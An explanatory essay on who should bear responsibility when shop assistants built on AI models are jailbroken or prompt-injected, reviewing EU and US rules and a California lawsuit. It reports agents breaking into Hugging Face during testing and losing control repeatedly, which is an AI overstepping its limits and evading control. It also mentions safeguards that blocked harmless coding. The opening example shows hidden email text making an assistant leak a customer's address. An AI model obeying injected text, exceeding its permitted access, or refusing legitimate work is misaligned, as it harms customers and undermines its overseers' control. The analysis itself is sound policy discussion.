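Suppose hidden text in an email makes the garden shop's assistant reveal another customer's address. The shop can protect its customers the same afternoon by cutting off the assistant's access to other customers' records. The developer can train the model to resist such text better, which may take weeks and probably won't work every time, but also helps thousands of other products.

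The customer whose address leaked could not have prevented it. A business that buys a ready-made assistant has more control, since its administrators can often switch off a model or disconnect an email account.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models and for those who build on them. According to AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026*, developers have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data since August 2, 2025. Developers of the most capable models must also test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

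The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In principle, the Commission could therefore order a developer to repair its safeguards.

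Companies that build on these models have had fewer duties so far. Since the same date, chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The garden shop's assistant would have to tell European customers that it is an AI. Providers of generative AI systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to meet the rules on AI-generated content, according to EY.

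Amendments in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, and until August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An assistant that handles garden-shop refunds probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The Act therefore puts pressure on developers to deal with jailbreaks but requires little of a shop like this beyond being open about its use of AI.

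### US orders, state laws and a lawsuit

The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The National Security Agency's director decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to qualify. The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026).

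The order rules out using this scheme to create compulsory licences for new models. It also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It gives product builders no new duties, and nobody can sue under it. But voluntary cooperation didn't prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls against Fable 5 ten days after the order.

States have gone further. By June 2026, California and New York had passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Their future was uncertain because a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily override certain state AI laws. The federal government had also joined the developer xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

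California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July incident in which OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The state accuses the company of unfair and unlawful business practices and says OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

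As of early December, the case is less than three weeks old and its claims are still allegations. No customer jailbroke a product in the Hugging Face incident, so a win for California wouldn't settle who pays when a customer jailbreaks a shop's AI assistant. But it could establish that a developer can be liable to the public for releasing or running a model without adequate safeguards.

### Where responsibility should fall

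The main argument for holding developers responsible is that only they can repair a hosted model, and one repair reaches every product built on it. Suppose 1,000 products share a weakness. If the developer could fix it for $1 million, but each builder would have to spend $10,000 to work around it, leaving it to the builders would cost $10 million in total. Developers also know far more about their models' weaknesses than a product builder such as a garden shop could find out. A developer that has to pay for the damage has a reason to fix a reported weakness in days rather than months.

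But if developers had to pay for every misuse, they would probably block more legitimate work to protect themselves. The repair of Fable 5 interrupted harmless coding even without such a rule. Developers also can't see how each product uses the model. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI can't tell from a refund request whether the shop sells $10 trowels or $5,000 mowers.

That is the best argument for making product builders responsible. The shop chose to connect the model to its payment system, it profits from the assistant, and it can add a refund limit with perhaps a day's programming. Under developers' contracts, builders are already responsible for how their customers use the model. But many builders are small and have no security staff, and they can't inspect the model or control when it changes.

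Responsibility should go to whoever could have prevented the harm most easily. If the assistant pays $1,074.99 because the shop let it take the amount from an email, the shop should bear the loss. If someone uses a jailbreak to get expert attack help from the model through an ordinary chat window, the developer is mostly responsible, since a small shop can't realistically recognise such help. The developer and the shop share responsibility for a leaked address if the developer knew of the weakness and the shop had given the assistant access to every customer's records for no good reason.
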